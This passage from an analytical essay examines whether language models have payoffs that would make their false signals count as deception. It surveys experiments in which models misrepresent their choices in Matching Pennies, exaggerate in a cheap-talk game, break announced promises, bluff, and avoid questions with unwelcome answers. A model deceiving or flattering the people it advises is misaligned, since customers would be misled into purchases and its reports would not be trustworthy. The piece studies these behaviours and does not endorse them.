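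The unknown constant is less of a problem. Adding 5 to the reward for every reply about a faulty product leaves the trained model unchanged, so we can't tell from the formula whether the adviser does better with faulty products or good ones. Skyrms's comparison doesn't require this information, because it only compares payoffs within one state.

The reward is also given only during training. When the adviser talks to a real customer, nobody scores the reply, and the model receives nothing if the sale goes through. Training has made the model tend to give the kind of replies that scored well. It may also have produced something inside the model that aims at the score, but the formula holds whether or not it did.

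### What training selected for

Some functional definitions of deception depend on why a signal exists, which a model's training history can explain. Reward in training plays the same role as payoffs in Skyrms's evolutionary model, so one can ask which effect of the false praise caused it to be rewarded.

If the model was trained with simulated customers, calling faulty products "good" was rewarded because the customers bought them. That would satisfy Birch's condition that selection maintained the sender's strategy partly because of the receiver's response. If raters gave the marks and just liked an upbeat tone, purchases didn't affect the reward. In a third possible history, the raters couldn't check the products and gave high marks to praise because they believed it. The false "good" then became common because it caused false beliefs, but in the raters rather than the customers. The same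 replies could get the same marks in all three histories, so even a complete list of rewards wouldn't show which one had taken place.

This makes selection a better source of payoffs than the bare reward for definitions based on history, such as Birch's or Artiga and Paternotte's. But selection is a poor guide to what the model itself favours, if it favours anything. Similarly, natural selection favoured traits that helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet many people use contraception.

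### Points written in the prompt

Points in a prompt avoid two of the reward's problems, because they are assigned to outcomes and are present when the model replies. It's less clear that they are worth anything to the model. Economists usually pay human subjects in experiments according to the points they earn, so that the points matter to the subjects. A language model receives nothing more for earning 20 points than for earning 0.

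Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, treat the instructions in the prompt as the model's goals. They adapt a functional definition from the study of animals, under which a sender deceives a receiver if the receiver takes a signal to mean something false and responds as if it were true, and the sender benefits from the response. A language model benefits if the response advances what the prompt asks for, assuming the recipient is rational but credulous.

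The main game in the experiment is a version of Matching Pennies. The model privately chooses A or B and then writes a message to the other player, who chooses last. The model earns 20 points if the two choices match, and the other player earns 20 if they differ. A model that has chosen A therefore gains if the other player believes that it chose B. The title calls the deception "unsolicited" because the prompt doesn't mention it. However, the prompt does tell the model to earn as many individual points as possible, both at the start and after the rules.

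Taylor and Bergen compared this game with four variations. In the first, called Nihilism, every outcome is worth 0 to both players. The second is Stag Hunt, a cooperative game in which both players can get their best outcome together. The third keeps the points of Matching Pennies but has the other player choose before the model writes, so the message can't affect anything. The fourth adds the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong." They ran 18 models, the newest from 2025, for 144 trials in each condition. A human rater who didn't know the condition and a language model from outside the experiment each classified every message, and a second human judged the cases where they disagreed. A trial counted as misrepresentation only if the message clearly named the action the model hadn't chosen.

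| Matching Pennies compared with | Models that misrepresented significantly more often in Matching Pennies |
|---|---|
| The game in which every outcome is worth 0 | 11 of 18 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 of 18 |
| Matching Pennies with the other player choosing first | 11 of 18 |
| Matching Pennies with the reminder about lying | 8 of 18 |

These counts don't correct for multiple tests. When Taylor and Bergen made that correction within each model, the effect of changing the payoffs remained significant in four models: Claude Opus 3, Gemma 3 12B, Magistral Small and Qwen3 30B Thinking. These are the same four that showed a difference between Matching Pennies and Stag Hunt. The other seven presumably dropped out because they didn't show that difference, since their p-values in the comparison with the all-zero game were below 0.001, small enough to survive a correction for two tests.

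Two explanations of the payoff results remain, both suggested by Taylor and Bergen. The first is that models in Stag Hunt may be protecting themselves when they announce the cooperative option, A, but choose the safe one, B. This happened in 244 trials, and the reverse in only 66. But if B's payoff is the same whatever the other player does, as it should be for a safe option, the false announcement gains the model nothing. The pattern therefore makes the choice of B look self-interested, but not the message. The second explanation is that models handle the numbers inaccurately, and that a payoff table full of zeros is easier to tell apart from Matching Pennies than Stag Hunt is.

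The change in the order of play is better evidence that the stated points guide the messages. The points are identical in both versions, but the message's power to affect the outcome differs. A model that misrepresented its choice whenever a prompt described a contest would do so equally often in both versions, and eleven models did not. However, the prompts also differ in wording, which can matter a great deal. In a follow-up with Llama 3 70B, Taylor and Bergen added a sentence saying that the other player could also see the points, and misrepresentation in Matching Pennies fell significantly. The model may have been responding sensibly to a better-informed opponent, or just to the extra sentence.

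Whether a model counts as deceptive also depends on whether the recipient is assumed to be credulous. The highest rate of misrepresentation in Matching Pennies was about 50%. If a model announces the wrong action half the time, whichever action it chose, its announcements carry no information. By Sobel's definition, the false announcements would then deceive a credulous recipient but not a rational one who knew how often the model misreported its action.

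Taylor and Bergen make no claim about whether the models intend to deceive. They compare the models with birds that feign injury and anglerfish that wave a lure, whose behaviour may come from selection or conditioning rather than intention. They don't think their results bear on whether models scheme in pursuit of their own goals. To show intention, one would have to establish that a model sent the message because of how it would affect the listener's belief.

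Payoffs written in the prompt may be enough for definitions that require only a benefit to the deceiver. Someone who bankrupts a friend at Monopoly acts on the game's payoffs without wanting the friend to be poor, and a bluff made during the game is still a bluff. Points in a prompt can be a model's payoffs in the same limited way if they affect what it does. If a prompt awards a model advising a shop's customers a point per sale, and the model gives false praise more often as a result, it is reasonable to call a sale the model's payoff in those conversations, but this doesn't show what its payoffs are under another shop's prompt.

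### A game with a known solution

Taylor and Bergen tested whether messages move in the direction that the points favour. A stricter test compares the messages with those that game theory predicts. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Truthful AI Advisors* from a cheap-talk game that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. The benchmark is meant to represent advisers whose operators want something other than the user's welfare, such as a purchase, but its conflict of interest exists only as a payoff rule in the prompt.

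The state θ is a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. It could be a product's quality. The sender sees it and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a number y. The payoffs are

$$U_R = -(y-\theta)^2, \qquad U_S = -(y-\theta-b)^2$$

The receiver wants to match the state, while the sender wants the receiver to overshoot it by the bias, b. With a bias of 0.12, a sender who sees a product of quality 0.40 wants the receiver to choose 0.52.

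Full honesty isn't an equilibrium. If the receiver believed every number, the sender would do better to add 0.12. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.12, the sender would do better to add 0.24, and so on. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium, the sender can credibly reveal only which of several intervals contains the state. The receiver responds with the midpoint of that interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two midpoints, so its preferred number has to lie halfway between them. This makes each interval longer than the one before it by 4b. The intervals have to fit between 0 and 1, which limits their number to

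$$N(b) = \left\lceil -\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{2}{b}}\, \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For biases of 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the limits are 7, 4, 3 and 2 intervals. With a bias of 0.12, the boundary is at 0.26, and the receiver chooses 0.13 or 0.63. A sender at the boundary would like 0.38, which is exactly halfway.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models in 39,569 calls. They chose four instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, before collecting any data. They later added four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. They gave each model 200 states at every bias, including zero. One version of the prompt stated the payoff rule neutrally, another instructed the model to maximise its own payoff, and a third stressed accurate and honest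 communication.

Most of the models' messages were single numbers rather than intervals, and the numbers followed a simple rule, the state plus the bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports lay within 0.002 of that sum. When the bias was zero, every model reported the state exactly. On a scale from 0, for messages that carry no information about the state, to 1, for messages that reveal it completely, the models averaged 0.960 at the smallest positive bias and 0.815 at the largest, compared with equilibrium values of 0.529 and 0.183. The models' averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls.

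The researchers score these messages against a receiver that has learned each sender's habits from its messages. If the message is 0.52, this receiver subtracts 0.12 and chooses 0.40, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating. The exaggeration also isn't deceptive by Sobel's definition, for the same reason that puffery isn't.

The wording of the prompt hardly mattered either. Hasani Balyani and colleagues call the difference between the payoff-maximising and honesty versions negligible. The 99.5% figure covers all three versions, so at that bias even models given the honesty prompt almost always added their bias, though that prompt still contained the payoff rule.

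The models may never have adopted the stated payoffs, or they may have adopted them and played badly. The researchers tested the second possibility by telling the models how many intervals the equilibrium has. The reasoning models then stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four almost never did. When the prompt gave an impossibly large number of intervals, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, and no other model did so in more than 2%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have been reproducing a familiar formula for whatever number it received rather than working out the equilibrium.

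Some models can thus produce the strategic answer with help, but don't produce it unprompted. Not producing it isn't evidence of bad play, because the strategic answer would have lowered their payoff. The table gives the sender's average loss at a bias of 0.12 for three ways of talking. The column for a literal receiver, who believes what the message says, is an added calculation from the same payoffs.

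| What the sender reports | Loss with a receiver who knows its habits | Loss with a literal receiver |
|---|---|---|
| The state | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| The state plus 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0.0006 |
| Which of the two intervals contains the state | 0.0496 | 0.0496 |

Reporting an interval is the worst of the three options for the sender with either receiver. The vagueness makes the receiver's choice less accurate, which adds to the sender's loss from its bias. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out, playing the equilibrium strategy hurts the sender when the receiver has already adjusted to the sender. In their experiment, the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

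The models' actual habit of adding the bias does much better in the table. It is as good as honesty with an experienced receiver and close to perfect with a literal one. The prompt gave the receiver's payoff in the neutral version, but it didn't state whether the receiver knew about the bias. A sender who had fully adopted the stated payoffs and expected a literal receiver would send just what these models sent.

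The models' numbers rise with the stated bias, so the experiment shows that they use it, but not whether they use it as a payoff. A model with no payoffs would produce the same pattern if it simply repeated the number the prompt described as desirable. The payoff-maximising prompt says that the sender wants the receiver to choose a number close to the state plus the bias, so a bare "0.52" might be a false report about the state, or it might be a request for the receiver to choose 0.52, which would not be a lie.

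A prompt in which the receiver subtracts 0.12 from any number it hears could separate these explanations. A sender pursuing the stated payoff should then add 0.24, while a model repeating the desirable number would still add 0.12. Hasani Balyani and colleagues propose a related next step, a game that rewards vagueness.

### Changing the game, the payoffs and the wording

The benchmark changes only one number in the game's payoff rule. Studies of broken promises compare whole games, so their results are harder to attribute to payoffs. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), nine models played six games with the stated goal of maximising their final payout. The experimenters assigned each model a public announcement, and the model then chose its real action. The experimenters sorted the broken announcements by who would gain from the break if everyone else did what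 they had announced.

| Effect of breaking the announcement | How often models did this when they could |
|---|---|
| The model gains and the group doesn't lose | 72.9% |
| The model gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The model doesn't gain and the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

The models took profitable deviations about half as often when the group would lose, though the group's loss shouldn't matter if only the stated payout counted. They may have brought a concern for others to the game, perhaps from training. But the rows draw on different games. In two of the six, every profitable deviation harms the group, and in two others none does. Only one game, about fishermen sharing a lake, offers all four kinds of deviation. Most of the apparent altruism also comes from that game, where models caught fewer fish than they had announced. A model that expected the others to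 catch more than they had promised might catch less to keep the lake from collapsing and protect its own catch.

These broken promises aren't straightforward cases of deceptive signalling either, since the models didn't write the announcements. A companion study, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let three models make their own announcements over ten rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 kept all of its announced promises in one game but broke 61.9% in another, and Llama-4-Maverick's rate of broken promises ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. The games differ in their rules and story as well as their payoffs, so the payoffs alone may not explain these differences.

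One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, shows that a rate of broken promises reveals little about the payoffs behind it. Diners split a bill equally, which tempts each to order the expensive dish. GPT-5.2 and Llama-4-Maverick both broke more than 96% of their announcements. The GPT-5.2 players settled on the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each. The Llama players announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned 2.99 each. It is hard to see what any Llama player gained from these false announcements, or whom they harmed.

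Experimenters can also be wrong about which payoffs they gave the model. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected such an error in the first version of their paper. In one of their games, each player holds a hidden value from 1 to 6 and claims a value at least that high, and the opponent may challenge the claim. The first version misstated the payoffs used in the program and the prompts. Under the payoffs the models actually saw, catching a bluff earns 4 points and a false accusation loses 2. If a claim is a bluff with probability p, challenging it gains 4p − 2(1 − p) on average, which is zero when p is 1/3. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculate, players with a value of 1 or 2 always bluff and everyone else is honest. Among players with a value of 3 or less, the group the paper tracks, the bluffing rate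 is therefore 2/3, rather than the 0.340 given in the first version.

The drift in recorded bluffing towards 0.34 over the rounds, which had made the old benchmark seem to fit, was largely a recording error. Some models had used up their token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned empty answers. The program recorded these as claims of 1, which can never be bluffs. Among valid answers, the bluffing rate stayed between 0.48 and 0.64. Pechon-Elkins and Chun also found that a fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as the equilibrium did. Whether one can infer a utility function from such choices is a separate problem.

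They then held the payoffs fixed and changed the words. One prompt presented the game as a story of claims and challenges, another as a formal mechanism, and a third gave little more than the payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at a rate of about 0.58 or 0.59 with all three prompts. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 0.08 with the story and between 0.65 and 0.67 with the other two. Only the story used the word "bluff", and the other two prompts displayed the range of legal claims more prominently, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Each model also played only ten games per version. Still, a payoff function copied from the prompt would be the same for all three versions, so it couldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini bluffed about eight times as often in two of them.

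## Can a model's payoffs be inferred from its choices?

Economists rarely know people's payoffs either, so they usually infer a utility function that would explain people's choices. A preference inferred this way is called a *revealed preference*, as opposed to a stated one. If the method worked for language models, an observer could fill in the adviser's blank payoff column from the adviser's choices, without copying numbers from the prompt or the training reward.

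### From choices to a utility function

The observer first collects choices, for example by offering the model two outcomes at a time and recording which it picks. The observer then checks whether the choices are consistent. If the model picks A over B and B over C, it should also pick A over C, a property economists call *transitivity*. If it picks C over A instead, no utility function can fit its choices, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

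Many experiments give the subject a budget to spend instead of a pair of options. The test for these experiments is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. Suppose the shop lets its adviser spend 2 a day on free extras for customers, more extras are always better, and their prices change daily.

| Day | Price of a cable | Price of a battery | Price of a case | The adviser buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
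| Monday | 2 | 1 | 3 | One cable |
| Tuesday | 3 | 2 | 1 | One battery |
| Wednesday | 1 | 3 | 2 | One case |

On Monday, the adviser chose a cable when it could have had two batteries for the same price, so a cable must be worth more to it than one battery. On Tuesday it chose a battery over two cases, so a battery must be worth more than a case. On Wednesday it chose a case over two cables, so a case must be worth more than a cable. No fixed set of values fits all three choices, although any two of them are consistent.

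In general, buying x when y costs no more reveals a preference for x over y. Under the axiom, if a chain of such purchases leads from x to y, the subject must never buy y when x is cheaper. The adviser violates this axiom, because a chain leads from the cable through the battery to the case, yet on Wednesday the adviser bought the case when the cable was cheaper. In the 1960s, the economist Sydney Afriat showed that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom exactly when some utility function that rises with quantity can explain all of them.

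Real choices also waver. Someone who prefers tea may still ask for coffee one time in four. In a *random utility model*, the chooser picks options with higher utility more often, but not always. The most common version is the logit model, which gives the probability of picking x over y as

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(U(x)-U(y))}}$$

The logarithm of the odds therefore equals the difference in utility. If the adviser picks A over B three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1, and A's utility exceeds B's by log 3, or about 1.10. If it also picks B over C three times in four, A's utility exceeds C's by twice that, about 2.20, which means odds of 9 to 1. So even without data on choices between A and C, the formula predicts that the adviser will pick A over C 90% of the time.

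Researchers test a fitted utility function on choices they didn't use to fit it. If the adviser picked A over C only 60% of the time, its choices would still be transitive, but the utility difference between A and C wouldn't equal the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C.

The fit can also give the rate at which a model trades one thing for another. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) offered models pairs of hotel rooms at varying prices and used a logit model to estimate each feature's dollar value. The same method could in principle estimate how many misled customers a sale is worth to the adviser.

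### Coherent rankings of outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the best-known claim that language models have utilities. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they used an algorithm to select the pairs likely to be most informative. They presented each selected pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

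Their random utility model differs slightly from the logit. It treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with its own mean, μ, and standard deviation, s. The probability of picking x over y is then the chance that a standard normal variable falls below

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}}$$

A model can thus have a firm opinion about one outcome and a vague one about another.

Larger models gave more decisive answers, and their preferences were less often circular. For the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and that the models do more than repeat opinions from their training text.

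The low rate of cycles is good evidence that a single ranking describes the model's answers, but much weaker evidence that the ranking reflects values. A program that always picked the longer description would also produce no cycles, and a utility function fitted to some of its choices would predict the rest almost perfectly. A model might also be predicting which answer people would expect from a well-behaved assistant. Mazeika and colleagues say they rely mainly on stated preferences, and nothing happens to the model or anyone else after it answers "A". Pooling answers from the two orders of presentation would also make a model that always answered "A" look indifferent between every pair of outcomes.

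### The scores behind a choice

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, went behind the answers to the scores that produce them. Suppose a model must choose with a single token. If u_i is the score of token i and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how widely the program samples, the probability of choosing i is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

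where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. This is the conditional logit, a random utility model that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, with the token's score in the place of its utility. Economists have to estimate a person's utilities from repeated choices, but anyone with access to a model's internals can read the scores directly.

The match holds for every model that samples in this way, whatever its training, so it can't show that a model has preferences. In the product adviser example, the score for a false "good" exceeds the score for "faulty" by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If we treated that gap as the adviser's payoff, any message it was likely to send would count as benefiting it, and a definition that required the sender to benefit would exclude almost nothing. An experimenter can use the scores to learn about outcomes only if they can separate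 an answer's label from what it stands for.

Buchanan and Foster did this with investments. They offered twelve models pairs of portfolios, labelled A and B, with stated average returns and standard deviations (a measure of risk), then swapped the labels and asked again. Suppose the score for A is 3 higher than the score for B the first time and 1 lower the second. Half the difference between these gaps, (3 − (−1))/2 = 2, measures the preference for the portfolio first labelled A. The remaining 1 is a bias towards the label A, which cancels out in the subtraction because it favours A both times.

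They used six tests, with 1 as a perfect score. The identical-portfolio test measures label bias, so it has to leave that bias in.

| Test | What a stable utility function requires | Scores of the twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Dominance | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 |
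| Continuity | Between a worse and a better portfolio lies one as good as the reference portfolio | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Choices from separate pairs form no cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Identical portfolios | Both labels are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| A clearly worse third portfolio | Adding it leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models did well on the tests about risk and return and badly on those about features that shouldn't matter. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, for example, scored 1.000 for transitivity but 0.000 for identical portfolios, where it almost always chose the same label. On the test that adds an option nobody should want, a score of 0.5 in a single comparison means that the added option changed the odds between the other two by a factor of three. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their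 strength is not.

This difference matters more for some definitions of deception than for others. To apply Skyrms's definition to the product adviser, we only need to know the order of the adviser's payoffs, that is, whether the adviser does better when the customer buys the faulty product or walks away. Fallis and Lewis compare a message's payoff with an average, and when there are more than two possible outcomes, that comparison depends on the sizes of the differences between payoffs.

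Buchanan and Foster then fitted a utility function to the choices:

$$V = \mu - \beta(\sigma^2 + \mu^2)$$

Here μ is the average return, σ is the standard deviation, and β measures the dislike of risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011, which is a wide enough range to change decisions. For example, one portfolio might return 5% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another 10% with a standard deviation of 30%. With a β of 0.003, their utilities are about 4.6 and 7.0, so the model should favour the riskier one. With 0.011, they are about 3.6 and −1.0, so it should favour the safer one.

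Buchanan and Foster tested the method against a known answer by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to choose according to utility functions they wrote, one with a β of 0.0001 and the other with a β of 0.0045. They then estimated β from the models' responses to choices not seen in training and got 0.000087 and 0.00456. These estimates are close, but the reported standard errors put both true values slightly outside the 95% confidence intervals, contrary to the paper's claim.

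So the method can find a utility function when one exists. But the training directly adjusted the scores for choices in this format, so the result does not show whether the new attitude to risk would affect the investment advice these models write in ordinary prose. Buchanan and Foster limit their claims to single-token choices between portfolios, which a model makes before any reasoning.

### Stated preferences and actual tasks

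A model's answer to a general question may not predict its choice in a particular case. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared the two using 23 general questions, each paired with several concrete scenarios. The probability that a model followed a given principle differed between the general question and the scenarios by an average of 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

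Some of these differences aren't inconsistencies. One general question is whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one of its scenarios, a car must hit two people to avoid hitting five. A model can accept the first trade and refuse the second without contradicting itself. Another general question is whether people put attractiveness before financial success when choosing a partner, which isn't about the model's preferences.

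Gu and colleagues call the choices in the scenarios revealed preferences, but Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Revealed Preferences* that these choices are hypothetical too. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The tasks were a shorter and a longer version of the same job in one experiment, questions to answer in another, and pieces of professional work in a third, where the researchers cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money. The statistical model was again a logit, with an extra term for the position of each option.

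At the same length of output, the models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. All 20 models avoided requests for product recommendations. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call "covert sycophancy". The fitted effect implies that a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one at the reference level only about 14% of the time.

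They also found, as Mazeika and colleagues had, that more capable models produce fewer cycles. For the questions, the correlation between capability and the probability of a cycle was −0.67. Some of this correlation seems to come from weaker models choosing by position. Excluding models with a strong position bias weakened it to −0.60 for the questions and to a statistically insignificant −0.25 for the professional work. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe the choices, but we can't infer a model's payoffs from its habit of picking the first option.

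Requiring the model to do the task is better than asking about imaginary parrots, because the choice now predicts something the model does. It is still an assumption that the task is a penalty or a reward for the model. The sycophancy result also doesn't show deception, because a model that picks a different question hasn't misled anyone. The experiment doesn't show what the model would tell a customer who asked about a faulty product if it had no other question to choose.

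Other evidence on coherence is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found only moderate coherence. They also describe *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), which used a different kind of test, a game where earning the maximum number of points brings a penalty, such as being shut down. Unlike a simple ranking, a trade-off like this can show how much of one thing a model gives up for another.

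Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether models' dollar valuations agree with one another. They gave six models a description of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another. If someone would pay $300 for one room and $250 for another, and both cost $200, the second room's price would have to fall by $50.

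The models' answers often failed to match in this way. Even the best-fitting set of valuations missed the average answers by 1.6% to 6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. But these answers are judgements about a described person's preferences, so they don't show that a model's own preferences are inconsistent, or that it has any. They do give a reason not to rely on asking the adviser what a sale is worth to it, since the number might depend on how the question is phrased.

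### Preferences that don't act as incentives

A coherent ranking would be more like a set of payoffs if the model acted to bring about the outcomes it ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do this. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure with seven models and four kinds of outcome. Three kinds concerned saving lives, and varied the people's religion, the people's nationality or the animals' species; the fourth was political policies. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 across the 28 fits and a minimum of 0.889.

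The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese into English. Zhou and Ackerman presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries in each of the 8,400 pairs, in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

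If the rankings acted as incentives, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. Excluding ties, they won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

This would mean little if the models couldn't improve their writing or the judges couldn't recognise an improvement. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three other comparisons on the same tasks.

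| Difference between the two prompts | Entries compared | How often they won |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred or a dispreferred outcome | Those for the preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| A plea for a strong effort, or none | Those with the plea | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | Those with "world-class" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, or no outcome | Those for the harmful outcome | 40.5% |

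The plea for effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. The prompts without the plea left room for improvement, but entries were no better when the prompt offered a preferred outcome instead. Zhou and Ackerman also found no sign that larger differences in utility had larger effects. Even with 1,000 lives at stake, the entries were no better than in a competition with no stated outcome. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

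The models may not have treated the sponsor's promise as real. Their poorer entries when the outcome was harmful count somewhat against this explanation, because the models evidently didn't ignore what the sponsor would fund. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, so the poorer entries could be a learned reaction to the words rather than an attempt to stop the sponsor's plan. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most advanced models, because of the cost, and they acknowledge that preferences might motivate behaviour in other settings.

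Their result still weakens the case for treating these rankings as payoffs. The models' rankings had no detectable influence in the competition, where a model had to connect the quality of an entry with the sponsor's decision. An adviser that misleads a customer to get a sale has to make a similar connection between what it says now and what the customer does later.

Preferences might affect a model's advice differently from its effort on tasks. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Recommending a charity is close to the original forced choice, since both require the model to say which of several causes is better. A preference could therefore affect an adviser's recommendations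 without any planning. If a model ranked one manufacturer above another, it might praise the preferred manufacturer's faulty products more often, even if it had no tendency to work towards a sale.

### Preferences inferred from games

Signalling games add another difficulty, because the value of a move depends on what the other player does. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tried to infer preferences from games with this dependence. In their three games, players pay into a common fund, share the cost of preventing a disaster, or draw on a limited resource. Their utility function weights the player's own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

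A player that keeps its money may be selfish, or it may have failed to think beyond the current round. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the preference weights together with several possible flaws in decision-making, such as short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last move and occasional random choices. They also measured the same preferences outside the games, using 15 established tests from behavioural economics and related fields.

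The preferences measured by these tests didn't consistently predict what the language models did in the games, but statistical models fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. Because the games have different rules, this is better evidence for something like payoffs than a ranking of hypothetical outcomes is. However, the experimenters used persona descriptions to give the language models 24 different sets of priorities, so the preferences may belong to the personas rather than to the underlying model.

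The calculation also needs an assumption about how the other player will behave. Cooperation could come from concern for a partner or from a mistaken belief that the partner will return the favour, so an observer who misjudges the belief will also misjudge the preference.

### Payoffs over what the customer does

For the product adviser, the relevant outcomes are that the customer buys a faulty product or walks away from it, which are much more specific than the outcomes in most of these experiments. A ranking that puts giant pandas above a tax reform doesn't help, since nothing the adviser says to a customer will bring about either one.

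An experimenter could ask the adviser to choose repeatedly between a sale and no sale. If it picked the sale three times in four, the logit formula would put the sale's payoff 1.10 higher. Given Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, though, we couldn't assume that this preference affects what the adviser says. Fallis and Lewis's definition requires a gain that helps to explain the misleading message, so a preference that appears only in answers to survey questions wouldn't be enough.

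The alternative is to infer the payoffs from the messages themselves. Let p(y | m) be the probability that the adviser assigns to the customer taking action y after message m, and let U_S(θ, y) be the adviser's payoff in state θ. With the payoffs measured in units that absorb the temperature, the logit formula becomes

$$\sigma(m \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_y p(y \mid m)\,U_S(\theta,y)\right)}{\sum_{m'} \exp\left(\sum_y p(y \mid m')\,U_S(\theta,y)\right)}$$

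The adviser calls faulty products "good" 60% of the time. If it expects customers to buy after "good" and never after "faulty", the formula implies that selling a faulty product is worth about 0.41 more to the adviser than no sale. If it expects only half of them to buy after "good", the difference must be about 0.81. Even perfect data on the messages alone wouldn't show which expectation the adviser has, so more than one payoff function would remain possible.

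Choices can still rule out some payoffs. If the adviser cared only about sales and expected the same of customers whether the product was good or faulty, the formula would give the same rate of praise for both. The adviser in the example praises every good product and only 60% of the faulty ones, so a flat commission can't be the whole explanation.

A better experiment would change what customers do with the information. Suppose the prompt says that the customer repairs broken goods and buys only faulty ones. An adviser that valued sales should now call good products "faulty". One that valued the customer's interests should report each product's condition correctly, and one with a habit of upbeat language should keep saying "good".

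## Why can different payoffs explain the same messages, and when does that change the verdict?

Computer scientists call inferring payoffs from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*, because ordinary reinforcement learning goes from a reward to behaviour. It is useful when a skill is easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of riding a bicycle, where it's hard to say what the rider is optimising.

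Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) characterises all the rewards for which a given strategy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because no action is then better than any other. An adviser with zero payoffs would do equally well by praising 60% of faulty products, all of them or none.

The logit model predicts that a chooser with zero payoffs picks every message equally often, so it rules out zero payoffs when some messages are more frequent than others. This prediction depends on assuming a particular relationship between payoffs and choices. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can infer little about payoffs from choices without such an assumption.

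### A planner and a reward

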